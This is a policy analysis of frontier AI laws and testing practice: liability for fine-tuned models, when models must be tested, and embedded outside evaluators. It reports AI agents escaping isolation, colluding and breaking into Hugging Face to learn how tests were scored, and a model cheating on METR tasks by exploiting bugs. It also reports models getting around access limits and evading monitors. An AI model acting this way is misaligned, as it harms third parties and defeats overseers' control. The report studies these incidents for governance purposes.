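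California's law could also be read to require a modifier to add the original developer's operations to its own, because the law includes "the original training run" in its count of operations. A student who spent $50 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would then be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the modified model. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since it wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

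#### The EU guidelines

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds that threshold, the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks.

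The Commission's reason is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies the provider can reasonably foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones, and under the Code of Practice it should consider them. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from these duties.

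Because the threshold is a fraction, it rises with the size of the model. The Commission wants to treat models of different sizes equally, since the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. But a company could use 3 × 10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 10^27 and stay below the one-third threshold, despite using 30 times the compute at which the EU presumes a new model poses systemic risk.

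The Commission treats fine-tuning services slightly differently. It considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own servers for a customer might count as the modifier. The customer's version would then be part of the company's own model, and the company would have to keep assessing its risks.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case, so a small fine-tune with a large effect on risk might still make someone a provider. But the Commission says elsewhere that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and gives the one-third rule as the test. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the guidelines never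 clearly define a model, which leaves unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A drug company then fine-tunes the model on biology and shares the result. If 10^24 operations cost $1 million, responsibility for the modified version would fall as follows:

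| The drug company's fine-tuning | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations, $10,000 | Original developer, as supporters read the bill | Original developer, but only through its disclosure duties | Original provider |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million | Original developer | The same | Original provider |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $40 million | Drug company | The same | Original provider |
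| 8 × 10^25 operations, $80 million | Drug company | The same | Drug company |

The EU threshold here is a third of 2 × 10^26 operations, or about 6.7 × 10^25. If the developer has kept its training compute secret and the drug company can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The $20 million fine-tune would then make the drug company a provider, with a provider's legal duties.

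The cheapest fine-tune, at $10,000, is the most worrying because removing a model's refusals usually costs far less than that. The drug company has no duties in that case under any of the three laws. If the original developer tested only the version it released, the modified model may never have been tested.

The drug company is probably better placed than the original developer to test the $20 million fine-tune. It knows which data it used, employs biologists, and has the finished model. But under SB 1047, the original developer would have had to anticipate such a fine-tune before releasing the weights.

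### The dispute over SB 1047

Supporters of open-source AI objected to making developers answer for other people's changes. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of open models, compared this in his newsletter *The Batch* (2024) to making motor manufacturers liable for any harm someone causes with a motor. He argued that the manufacturers would either close down or make motors too small to be useful. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would make them act defensively.

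The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill but had a similar doubt. As the bill stood in June 2024, the original developer was responsible for versions fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures that the committee considered roughly right, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. Since data amounting to one part in 65 million of the original training text could change a model's behaviour, a developer would have had to account for a huge range of possible changes.

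Supporters replied that the bill didn't require a guarantee. The June version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives were safe, and the August amendments changed this to "reasonable care". Calvin explained the change by saying that "not all potential harms could be foreseen". Reasonable care is already the usual standard in negligence cases.

They also pointed out that a developer would not have been responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. According to Calvin, a developer "would only be held liable if their model materially enabled the malicious actor". A model would not meet that standard if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer.

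Li had also objected that the bill's shutdown requirement might make programmers hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so the requirement didn't cover weights that other people had downloaded.

A developer can easily foresee that a model may lose its safeguards, and can test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals, without predicting who will remove them or how. By August 2024, researchers had repeatedly shown that removing refusals was cheap.

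Abilities added by later training are much harder to foresee. In June 2024 the committee estimated that the most advanced models had taken about 10^25 operations to train. SB 1047 could therefore have left the original developer responsible for a model even after someone else had trained it further with more than twice that many operations. No test before release could show what someone would use that much compute to teach a model.

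Under a reasonable care standard, a court could decide that a careful developer wouldn't have foreseen such a change. But the developer would have learned the court's decision only after the harm, when it could no longer take back the weights. Some developers might have kept their models closed to avoid the risk, even if they would have won in court.

### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

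Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating every modifier would be very difficult. In early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Their makers range from individuals to multinational companies, and most pose little risk of mass harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm, though they note that it is hard to prove the modification caused the harm.

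They conclude that rules for original developers will be necessary. They would add duties, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities, for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This would suit the drug company in the example. But a compute threshold is a poor way to identify such modifiers, because a small amount of training on a dangerous subject may raise the risk more than a large amount on customer service. A rule based on the subject of the training would be better targeted, though harder to check from outside.

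None of this would stop criminals, who won't test or report a model they modify. Only the original developer can make the modification harder for them.

### Can developers make weights resist harmful modification?

Researchers have mainly tried either to train a model so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning or to leave dangerous material out of its training data. If either approach worked well, a developer would have fewer possible modifications to account for when releasing weights.

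#### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning removed earlier safeguards much more easily. In a later comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR resisted tampering best but badly damaged the model.

The result depended heavily on how testers ran the attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another method and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. They warned that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

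Tamper-resistant training may still make attacks harder. But a developer that relied on it to justify a release would have to show that the training withstands attacks its inventors didn't try, and the developer couldn't repair the released weights if someone broke the safeguard a month later.

#### Filtered training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The tenfold improvement cited in the Singapore Consensus comes from this experiment.

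Filtering probably works better than tamper-resistant training because the model never learns the material, so an attacker has to teach it that material rather than recover it. That takes more data and expertise, which fewer attackers have. But the models were tiny by frontier standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Filtering may work less well for hacking. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from the training data of a new frontier model, which lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous model scored 40%, the new one would still score twice as high.

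Such a small reduction is plausible because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A developer can leave descriptions of attacks out of the training data, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what an attacker needs. Dangerous biology may depend more on specialised facts, which are easier to separate from the rest of the subject.

If the developer then published the weights, anyone could try to restore what it had removed. The scores of 90% and 80% wouldn't show how hard that would be. To find out, a tester would have to fine-tune the filtered model on hacking and see how quickly its score returned to 90%.

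Filtering also does little against modifications that don't change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Someone who connects a filtered model to a search engine or a collection of papers may therefore restore some of the knowledge the developer left out, without fine-tuning.

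## When must a model be tested, and when must it be tested again?

California's SB 53 ties its reporting deadline to a model's release, while the EU expects providers to assess a model throughout its life. Developers have started doing more before release, partly because OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

### How California's deadline moved

Early drafts of SB 1047 asked developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Since the model would not yet exist to be tested, a developer could only have forecast its capabilities from smaller models.

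Until August 2024, the bill also required developers to describe, before training, the specific tests they planned to run. Amendments that month required this description only before release. Calvin explains that a developer may not be able to specify every test at the start because testing can be iterative. For example, if a model proves surprisingly good at finding flaws in hospital software, its testers will want a new test for that. The developer would still have needed a general testing procedure before training.

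A developer who chooses tests after seeing the model can favour the ones that give reassuring results. It could avoid much of this problem by committing to a minimum set of tests in advance and adding others later. The final bill didn't require such a commitment, though an auditor could have seen which tests the developer chose.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The deadline is for publishing results, so a developer could finish testing the night before deployment. In the AGORA archive's text of the law, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Outside testers and the company's own staff can therefore use a model for months before the report is due.

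| | Before training | Before staff use the model | Before or at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early drafts | A safety determination, if the developer could make one | Further duties if it could not | Further duties if it could not |
| SB 1047, final text | A written protocol with a testing procedure | A risk assessment, unless the use is only for training or evaluation | A risk assessment and a record of the specific tests |
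| SB 53 | No assessment of the model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | A transparency report |
| EU Code of Practice | Assessment begins when training does | Lighter tests at points the provider chooses | A full risk assessment |

### Who decides when a model has changed enough?

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the term. Large developers decide in their own frameworks what counts as a substantial modification, so two companies could treat the same update differently. Anthropic also thinks developers should update their system cards after substantial modifications.

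OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both SB 53 and the EU Code, but it doesn't define "substantially modified" either. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI could sensibly use the same criteria in California, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

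A developer also has to choose which earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose a company counts a gain of ten points on a hacking test as substantial, and its monthly chatbot updates each add three points. If it compares each version with the previous month's, it will never have to publish a new report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it will have to publish a new report with the fourth update, when the total gain reaches 12 points. SB 53 doesn't rule out either method.

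OpenAI's framework avoids this problem for its most capable models in the EU. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its report, partly by considering whether the model's capabilities have materially changed since the last update. A series of small changes should therefore eventually count as a material change.

### Testing over a model's whole life

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run. Any later development by the same provider, even after release, counts as part of the same model, and the provider must keep assessing risks throughout the lifecycle.

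METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might do this. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, and doesn't present it as a recommendation. The imaginary developer runs lighter, possibly automated tests:

- each time the model's effective compute doubles (effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods)
- after each phase of post-training
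- before giving more teams access to the model
- before giving it new tools or other abilities
- before using it to run significant internal operations
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

If training methods stay the same, a run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations will double three times, so the first trigger will lead to three rounds of tests. But that trigger could miss changes that take little compute and still matter a great deal, such as fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a search engine. The triggers for post-training and new tools cover these cases.

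The developer in METR's example then carries out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and again whenever something material changes. It also reassesses its most capable models every six months, except when nothing has changed, a more capable model is less than a month from release, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

OpenAI's framework has similar exceptions, but its first one mentions only the model's capabilities, while METR's example also requires that the model's tendencies and the tools and access it has remain the same. A model that has become more likely to ignore instructions, but whose capabilities are unchanged, might therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception, though the change in its behavior could still trigger an update under the general rule on risks. OpenAI also says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when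 it releases an updated model.

Anthropic also reassesses risk periodically. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, so the company has to reconsider older models even if it hasn't updated them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports.

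Retesting on a fixed schedule is useful because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for example if someone builds better software around it. OpenAI accounts for this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Retesting is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix or recall the copies people have downloaded.

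### Why use inside the company matters

Employees often use a model long before the public can. They may give it access to company code, internal messages and powerful computers, and some work with versions that have fewer safeguards. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm at this stage.

A company can also use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. A testing deadline tied to release does little about this risk, since the company could get most of the benefit of such a model without releasing it.

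SB 53 places only light requirements on internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Suppose a company sends the state a summary on 1 January, its staff start using a new model on 5 January, and it releases the model on 15 March. The next summary isn't due until 1 April, so the state might hear nothing about the model during the ten weeks when only staff are using it. The law also doesn't require the company to finish an assessment before its staff start using the model.

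Company frameworks vary in how far they cover this period. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and the Code applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's separate, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* goes further in one respect. If a model reaches the Critical level during development, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for the development work itself, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

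Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

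OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is a good reason to start with limited, closely monitored use before a wider release. But this early use exposes the company's own staff and systems to a model whose worst behaviour nobody has yet seen, so the company needs some evidence of safety first.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The test caused this harm before anyone had used its results to make a release decision.

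The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

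The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't have records of all the relevant activity. The records they had were too long for people to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The broad account is well supported, but some detailed figures are estimates.

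The incident shows a difficulty with testing for the worst case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could test their cyber abilities fully. The version that gives the most informative result is also the most dangerous to run. Before measuring how well a model can break into computers, a developer needs to know that the model can't break out of the test, but breaking out depends on the same ability the test is meant to measure. The developer can reduce this problem by testing earlier, weaker versions first and tightening the isolation as they improve.

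SB 53's transparency report could not have prevented the attack, because the report isn't due until the model is released. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The state wants a court to order the company to adopt safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

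OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Like the early drafts of SB 1047, the proposal would require a safety argument well before release, but here the developer would be partway through training and so would have a model to test.

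OpenAI described its new procedures on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to EconoTimes, the stages work as follows:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains models without live internet access, in isolated computing environments. Teams of its own models try to escape, which tests the barriers. If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
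2. **Use by staff.** Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with the internet and company systems.
3. **Public release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

The review before staff use fills a gap in SB 53, but OpenAI conducts it and decides what counts as passing. If the company included the review in the framework it publishes under SB 53, skipping it would break California law.

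The new barriers aren't perfect either. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it dealt with the problem. It doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

### What earlier and more frequent testing costs

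Delay is probably the largest burden for a company racing its competitors. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

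Safety work also takes computing power that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, not including the tests. Investigating a failure can be expensive too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free.

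Some early tests will also be wasted, because a half-trained model may fail a task that the finished one can do easily, and the developer will have to test again. This is a reason to run cheap, automated tests often and save expensive exercises with people for a nearly finished model. The automated tests can still catch a sudden jump in ability, and they make a developer less likely to discover a serious problem a week before launch.

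### How much time testers get

None of the American state laws sets a minimum time for testing or requires developers to disclose how long it took. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but METR had only half that with Mythos 5.1.

More time can improve the evidence considerably. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first planned to have METR's investigators on its premises for two days. It then invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them more complete records because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

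Frequent releases make it harder to find time for testing. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. An evaluation of 20 business days takes four weeks, or about 40% of that interval. A company can train its next model while it tests the current one, but it needs enough staff and computing power for both.

Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the period of 60 days or more that he discusses elsewhere in the post, but he expects it to give researchers more time to study each model. An evaluation of the length the Code suggests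 would take twice as long as the 14-day period.

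## Who checks a developer's tests, and should the law require it?

Outsiders usually check a developer's tests only if the developer agrees. Private evaluators and the US and UK government institutes all work this way, and no American state law in force requires an outside test before a model's release. The EU's Code of Practice calls for one, with exceptions. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a bill that would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies.

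Outside evaluators have found problems that developers missed, which is a good reason to require outside evaluation. But there are few evaluators, some have close ties to the developers, and a law can't quickly change either fact.

### Private evaluators and government testers

METR is the evaluator that developers have given the most access. Most of its funding comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a lot of free credit for running their models. It also gets funding from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

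METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without the companies' help because the weights were public.

Other private evaluators specialise, with SecureBio testing for biological risks and Apollo Research looking for models that secretly work against their developers. Large firms are also entering the field. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

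The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with developers. In August 2026 the White House also finished a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. These tests take place before a model's wider release, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that they are voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can therefore decline, and tests for hacking don't measure the risk from biological weapons.

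The EU's AI Office has more power, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can do this when a company's documents leave questions open, or to investigate a systemic risk. The power is for particular cases, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company tests each model before release.

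### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator can't learn about these procedures by testing the model.

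An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators.

Anthropic started with METR in October. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

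OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

| Assessor | What it assesses | Access | Main limits |
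|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, with records of its behaviour | The first phase covers only that run |
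| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but these terms fall well short of that. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and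 that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

The rules on conversations could hide important findings. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

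The four assessments also leave out much of what frontier AI laws cover. They examine alignment, monitoring and safeguards during training and internal use, but none tests whether someone could use the model to build a weapon, with or without further fine-tuning.

### Can evaluators remove safeguards or fine-tune the model?

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators a version of a model without safeguards. METR (2026) evaluated both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions, in June 2026. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute helpful-only models to test OpenAI's safeguards.

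Permission to fine-tune seems much rarer. It isn't on METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol, or in the terms that Transluce published. METR's agreement with OpenAI for the reinforcement learning run allows "elicitation experiments", which might include some training or might only mean better prompts.

The outside reviewers worked from documents even when the study was about fine-tuning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of an earlier model's answers. It then recommended changes, and OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself.

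An evaluator who isn't allowed to train the model has to rely on the developer's estimate of what further training could add. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, but only after its release, which is too late to affect the decision to release it.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to giving evaluators a right of access. The working conditions that Appendix 3.4 sets for testers, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards, also apply to outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

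- The model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk.
- The company searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for failed searches is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a company offering unattractive terms might find no evaluator and still comply. The Code gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation, so evaluators can argue that they should be allowed to fine-tune the model, though they have no clear right to do so.

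### What outside checks have found

Two exercises listed in METR's *Updates* show that outsiders can find new vulnerabilities in a developer's systems within weeks. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another research organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

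Developers rely on this kind of monitoring when they argue that a misbehaving model could do only limited harm, so the weaknesses affected the companies' safety arguments as well as their software. One or two people found the weaknesses in less than a month, which suggests that the companies had not examined their own systems closely enough.

Government testers have had similar results. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

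Outsiders can also help a developer improve its tests, as METR did with ProtocolQA in its review of the gpt-oss study.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it helps to have someone without a product to sell interpret the results. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in a task to find the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

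| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |

METR published all three results and said none was a robust measurement. A company that wanted a reassuring number could have reported only the first. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on other scores OpenAI had supplied, so the check wasn't fully independent.

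Outside evaluators miss things too. In the same report, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed its model's misbehaviour. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had warned that pre-release tests can't establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

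These cases show that outside checks can find important problems, but not how often they do, because evaluators' published findings leave out any problems they missed, and nobody can count those.

### How California dropped audits and came back to them

Starting in January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer was complying with the bill, including its testing duties. According to the California Legislature's summary, the developer would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request. The developer would have chosen the auditor, who wouldn't necessarily have tested the model.

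Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, as LAist reports. He was also concerned that it did not protect against risks from small developers, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. Neither objection is specific to audits, and the concern about small developers is an argument for a broader law.

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended that independent outsiders evaluate advanced models, CalMatters reported in 2025. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law relies on companies' own disclosures, backed by incident reports, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. It also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according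 to the Governor of California (2025).

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the heads of two leading developers were asking for outside evaluators themselves. Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

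The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, call for minimum safety standards set by the state, independent verification that companies meet them, and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects the evaluators and who pays them.

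AB 1, the ASSURE Act, followed on 7 December. It would amend SB 53, and its author describes its main provisions in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026):

- Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.
- The state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers.
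- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. These could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

The bill would also cover more companies. It would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*. A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and no customers has only light duties under SB 53 but would face the bill's strictest rules.

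A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the figures. It would also let the state delay the use of new models for automating AI research. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

### Should the law require outside checks?

#### Disclosure with verification

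Supporters of SB 53's approach say that governments don't yet know enough to prescribe the right tests. In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues write that acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could expose the public to serious risks. They favour an approach they call "trust but verify". Companies, which have much of the expertise, would design their own practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies would verify what the companies say.

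This lets testing methods improve without a new law each time and produces public evidence that lawmakers can use later. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

So far, verification has been weak. SB 53 does not place state evaluators inside the companies. Bauer-Kahan says it isn't clear that the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, were serious enough for the law to require a report. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to share it.

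#### Mandatory independent checks

Supporters of AB 1 think a company shouldn't be able to choose whether anyone checks its work. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly on independent verification, said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Bauer-Kahan similarly argues that accountability can't depend on companies' "willingness to share information".

OpenAI's dealings with its assessors are good evidence for this view. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but by November the company was offering much narrower access, and no one could make it keep the promise. A legal duty to admit assessors would also protect more open companies from falling behind rivals that admit none.

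Mowshowitz quotes several OpenAI employees who support AB 1 and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will support it too. He expects opponents to say that such laws favour the leading companies. He rejects this claim because the meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies.

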